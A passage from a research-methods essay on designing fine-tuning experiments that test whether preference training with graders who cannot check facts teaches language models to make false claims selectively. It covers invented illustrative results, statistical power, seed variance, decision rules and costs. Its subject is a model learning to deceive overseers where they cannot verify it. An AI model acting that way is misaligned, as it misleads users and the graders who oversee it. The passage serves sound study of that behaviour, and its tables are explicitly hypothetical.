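| Neither | 29 | 30 | 31 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

These rates, together with invented results for permits and lighthouses, give the following contrasts in percentage points.

| World | Access | Framing | Interaction | Permit spillover, plain | Permit spillover, fiction | Held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly drift | 35 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Mainly persona selection | 18 | 13 | 28 | 20 | 2 | 24 |
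| Both | 31 | 11 | 22 | 12 | 2 | 26 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The access effect is 18 points even where persona selection is nearly the only cause, so a study that varied only access would find a sizeable effect in three of the four worlds and could not be used to tell those three apart. False claims about the lighthouses rise in the same three worlds, so they do not help much either. The interaction and the permit questions are the most useful for separating the two causes.

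In the "neither" world, false claims rise from 14% to about 30% in every arm, including the one trained on coin tosses. Someone who had trained only the unchecked, plain arm would have attributed the increase to weak grading.

Where in the model the change occurred is a separate result.

| World | Ranking change | Cutoff change, points | Refit probe's AUROC in UP | Location of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
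| Mainly drift | −0.01 | −2 | 0.98 | In the output, as the strict form predicts |
| Mainly persona selection | −0.02 | −26 | 0.98 | Scores shifted past the cutoff, but true and false remain distinct |
| Both | −0.33 | −41 | 0.97 | The encoding changed, but true and false remain distinct |
| Neither | −0.01 | −1 | 0.71 | Much of the distinction has gone, in the demonstration-only arm too |

This example pairs causes with locations arbitrarily. In the last row, both frozen-probe contrasts are close to zero because the two arms lost the distinction equally, which ordinary forgetting would explain. This is why the table includes the refit probe.

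### Why each training run counts once

Suppose the experimenter trains one model per arm, asks each 2,000 questions and finds false-claim rates of 30% and 42%. Treating the questions as independent gives the 12-point difference a standard error of only 1.5 points, which overstates the evidence because random variation in training affects all of a model's answers. If repeated runs of the same arm have a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error of the difference between two single runs is 6√2, or 8.5 points. Asking more questions would not reduce the variation between runs, and the experimenter cannot estimate that variation with only one run per arm.

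With n runs per arm and a between-run standard deviation of σ, the standard error is σ√(2/n) for a difference between two arms and σ√(4/n) for the interaction, which involves four arms. The table assumes σ = 6 and a true effect of 12 points. Power is the probability of a statistically significant result in the right direction.

| Contrast | Runs per arm | Standard error | Expected t | t needed | Power |
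|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms | 2 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.30 | 22% |
| Two arms | 5 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.31 | 79% |
| Interaction | 5 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 2.12 | 55% |
| Interaction | 9 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.04 | 83% |

Two runs do badly partly because two values estimate σ very poorly, which raises the t value needed for significance. Five runs are reasonable for comparing two arms, but they would detect an interaction of 12 points only slightly more than half the time. The invented interactions of 22 and 28 points would be much easier to detect.

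A common planning formula appears in Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about reinforcement learning on one or a few graphics processors (GPUs). For 80% power, it gives

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2σ² / Δ²

runs per arm, where Δ is the true difference. With the standard deviation of about 5 points in Verma's own runs, a 5-point difference needs 16 runs per arm and a 2-point difference needs 99. For the lakes (σ = 6, Δ = 12), the formula gives about four. It relies on the normal curve, which is optimistic for so few runs, and four would in fact have a power of about 65%. Verma also warns that σ must come from independent runs. Variation between checkpoints of one run, or between samples of questions, is a different quantity.

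### How much repeated runs vary

Six points is a fairly cautious guess for σ. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of *PRIOR* (2026), two versions run three times each had standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned one configuration with three seeds (the starting numbers for a program's random choices) and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4. That result invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. Three runs are too few to estimate σ precisely, and the 95% interval from these three is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

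The noise depends on the outcome measured as well as the training. Across the same three seeds, the median length of the Greek model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, while its rate of failing to give an answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. A pilot for the lakes therefore has to measure the false-claim rate itself. The noise may be greater than in large-scale training, because *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that seeds mattered most on small datasets, and 6,000 pairs is a small one. However, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that DPO generally made its models less sensitive to the seed.

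Changing only the seed can miss most of the variation. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, trained an agent that operates websites, using every combination of three independently collected batches of training data and eight seeds. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. On the hardest task, the batch accounted for 48%, and much of the rest was unexplained variation between runs. When they drew subsamples from one batch instead of collecting new batches, the measured standard deviation on that task fell from 0.36 to 0.18, and the results no longer included any complete failures.

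The starting checkpoint raises the same problem. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that varying the seed from one shared starting model does not show how much results would vary if the whole pipeline were rerun. For the lakes, each replication should therefore be a block with its own invented lakes, documents, taught checkpoint and messages, with all six arms starting from that block's checkpoint.

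Running the arms in blocks may also cancel some noise. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared two training methods on three matched seeds. On the smaller model, one method beat the other by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, a standard deviation of 0.17. The methods' separate standard deviations, 0.46 and 0.60, would imply a standard deviation of 0.76 for the difference between unmatched runs. Three pairs are too few to rely on such a reduction when choosing the number of blocks.

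An average can be misleading if only some runs collapse. On Sahu and Pandey's hardest task, about 40% of runs clustered near a success rate of 0.09 and 60% near 0.80. A statistical test found little sign of two clusters in five runs (p = 0.38) and only suggestive evidence in ten (p = 0.07). Their earlier draft had concluded from a score of 0 out of 14 that training could not fix this failure, but later runs of the same method scored up to 0.86. If 30% of runs collapse, there is a 49% chance of seeing no collapse in two runs and a 17% chance of seeing none in five. The lake study should plot every run and report the share that collapsed.

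### Randomising facts within one run

Training a single model on both kinds of lake, as in the original lake experiment, takes less compute. The two halves share the same seed, data and checkpoint, so chance effects on the whole run largely cancel when the halves are compared. With 500 test lakes in each half, one run could estimate the difference to within about 5.5 points.

If training on one half affects answers about the other, the difference within a run is still precise, but it no longer measures the full effect of checking. Suppose separate models make false claims about 10% of lakes when graders check everything and 40% when they check nothing, a difference of 30 points. A mixed model makes false claims about 20% of its checked lakes and 38% of its unchecked ones, a difference of 18 points. Weak grading of the unchecked lakes has also doubled the false-claim rate on the checked ones.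 Bottman and Oblomkov estimated that such spillover could be nearly complete between two kinds of question early in training. The difference within a run would then be close to zero, however much harm the grading did.

The persona selection account predicts this kind of spillover, so randomising within a run can hide the effect the account describes. That cheaper design is still the most direct test of whether one model learns to bluff selectively. If there is money for both designs, researchers can estimate the spillover, here 10 points, by comparing the checked lakes in the mixed model with those in a fully checked model.

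### Decision rules for mixed results

Results rarely match any of the four worlds exactly, so the experimenter needs rules for classifying effects before seeing the results. Suppose 12 points is the smallest effect that would matter. An effect is "present" if its 95% interval lies entirely above zero, "absent" if the interval lies between −12 and 12 and includes zero, and "undecided" otherwise. In the table, "access" means UP − CP for the lakes.

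| Access | Interaction | Permit spillover | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Absent | Absent in the plain arms | Drift |
| Present | Present, with access absent under the fiction note | Present in the plain arms, absent under the fiction note | Persona selection |
| Present | Present, with access still present under the fiction note | Present in the plain arms, absent under the fiction note | Both |
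| Present | Present, with access still present under the fiction note | Present under both notes | Persona selection, with a note that only partly worked; drift undecided |
| Present | Absent | Present in the plain arms | Neither account as stated; look for a shared bias or notes that the model ignored |
| Absent | Absent | Absent | Neither, provided that the planted errors confirm the difference in access |

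More runs are needed if the results show any other combination, or if a cell that the conclusion depends on is undecided. The rows for "both" and for a partly effective note differ only in the permit questions under the fiction note. If the note has removed the change of character, any remaining false claims should be confined to facts that graders could not check, so if false claims about permits remain as well, the note has probably removed only part of the change.

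Concluding that drift acts alone takes more runs than detecting persona selection, because it requires evidence that the interaction is small. With σ = 6 and five runs per arm, the interval for the interaction extends 11.4 points on either side of the estimate. The estimate would have to fall within 0.6 points of zero for the interaction to count as absent, so the invented estimate of 2 in the drift world would leave the question undecided. With nine runs per arm, any estimate within about 3.8 points of zero would be enough.

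The experimenter does not use the probe results in these rules, but reports them beside the conclusion about the cause. The result about location can be clear even when the cause is undecided. If the random-preference arm changes as much as the unchecked, plain arm, the experimenter does not attribute the plain arm's change since SFT to either cause, whatever the probe results are.

### Released checkpoints and what a small laboratory could run

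A laboratory can start from an existing SFT checkpoint. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Their developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The diagram in Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement shows SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as separate stages for both the chat models and the models that reason at length. The 7B chat model after SFT would be a sensible starting point for the lakes.

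The older OLMo 2 family has models in four sizes. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), each size had its own mix of preference data, and the 1B and 13B models had extra rounds of reinforcement learning. A trend in truthfulness across the four sizes could therefore reflect the preference data or the extra reinforcement learning.

Researchers can use released checkpoints to try out questions, find prompts that lead an SFT model to make false claims, and choose a probe layer. With open training data, they can also search for test items that the model was trained on. Du and colleagues deliberately included some true statements from an open SFT dataset to check that their results also held for material in the training data.

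These checkpoints cannot replace the six arms. Each stage has one released model, and Ettinger and colleagues ran the post-training stages of the 32B model several times with different settings, so a released model is presumably a selected run rather than a typical one. The stages also differed in more than what graders could check.

The costs below are rough estimates for a 7B model. They assume 4 GPU-hours to teach each block's checkpoint, 2 for each preference or imitation run, and 1 to test each trained model. They use Ettinger and colleagues' price of $2 per hour for an H100, a common data-centre GPU. Pilots and failed runs could multiply the total several times, and generating the documents costs extra.

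| Part | Rough size | Within reach of a small laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on released checkpoints, with facts in the prompt | A few GPU-hours | Yes |
| Six arms, five blocks | 110 GPU-hours, $220 | Yes |
| Six arms, nine blocks | 198 GPU-hours, about $400 | Yes |
| Human choices for five blocks, at one minute per pair | 1,000 hours of work | Only with a budget for graders |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model, two arms, models of 1 to 4 billion parameters | A separate set of repeated runs | Probably, after a pilot |
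| Repeated reinforcement learning at 32B | About $226,000 for one long run | No |

The last figure applies the same price to about 113,000 GPU-hours, based on Ai2's statement that it extended the training of its 32B reasoning model for 21 days on 224 GPUs.

Human judges would cost far more than computing, so an AI judge could make most of the choices. Its prompt would include the survey record in the checked arms and omit it in the others. Because the lakes are invented, even a very capable judge cannot check claims about them without the record. People could grade a sample of perhaps 300 pairs to show whether they prefer the same falsehoods as the AI judge. If they do not, the study still tests the effect of checking, but its results apply only to AI judges.

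### A checklist for published studies

| Look for | Without it |
|---|---|
| A checkpoint from the end of SFT, and a demonstration-only arm | The change may come from SFT or from further training |
| Several runs per arm, with new data draws and errors calculated across runs | The difference may be an accident of one run |
| Checkability measured with planted errors, for the grader that supplied the reward | "Expert" or "hurried" graders may have caught more or fewer errors than the label suggests |
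| Evidence that the model knew the answers in every arm | Guessing can look like deception, as in the original QuALITY experiment |
| A random-reward or random-preference control | Training may have changed the model whatever the reward was for |
| Checkable and uncheckable questions put to the same model | Drift and persona selection predict the same rise |
| Equal numbers of questions with a true "yes" and a true "no" | A bias towards one word can look like dishonesty |
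| An irrelevant-prompt control for any reframing | The model may have attached its behaviour to the added words |
| A named test of belief before and after training; for probes, both ranking and cutoff, with a refit | A shifted cutoff can look like lost knowledge |
| Contrasts and exclusions recorded before training | The published contrast may be the one that happened to work |
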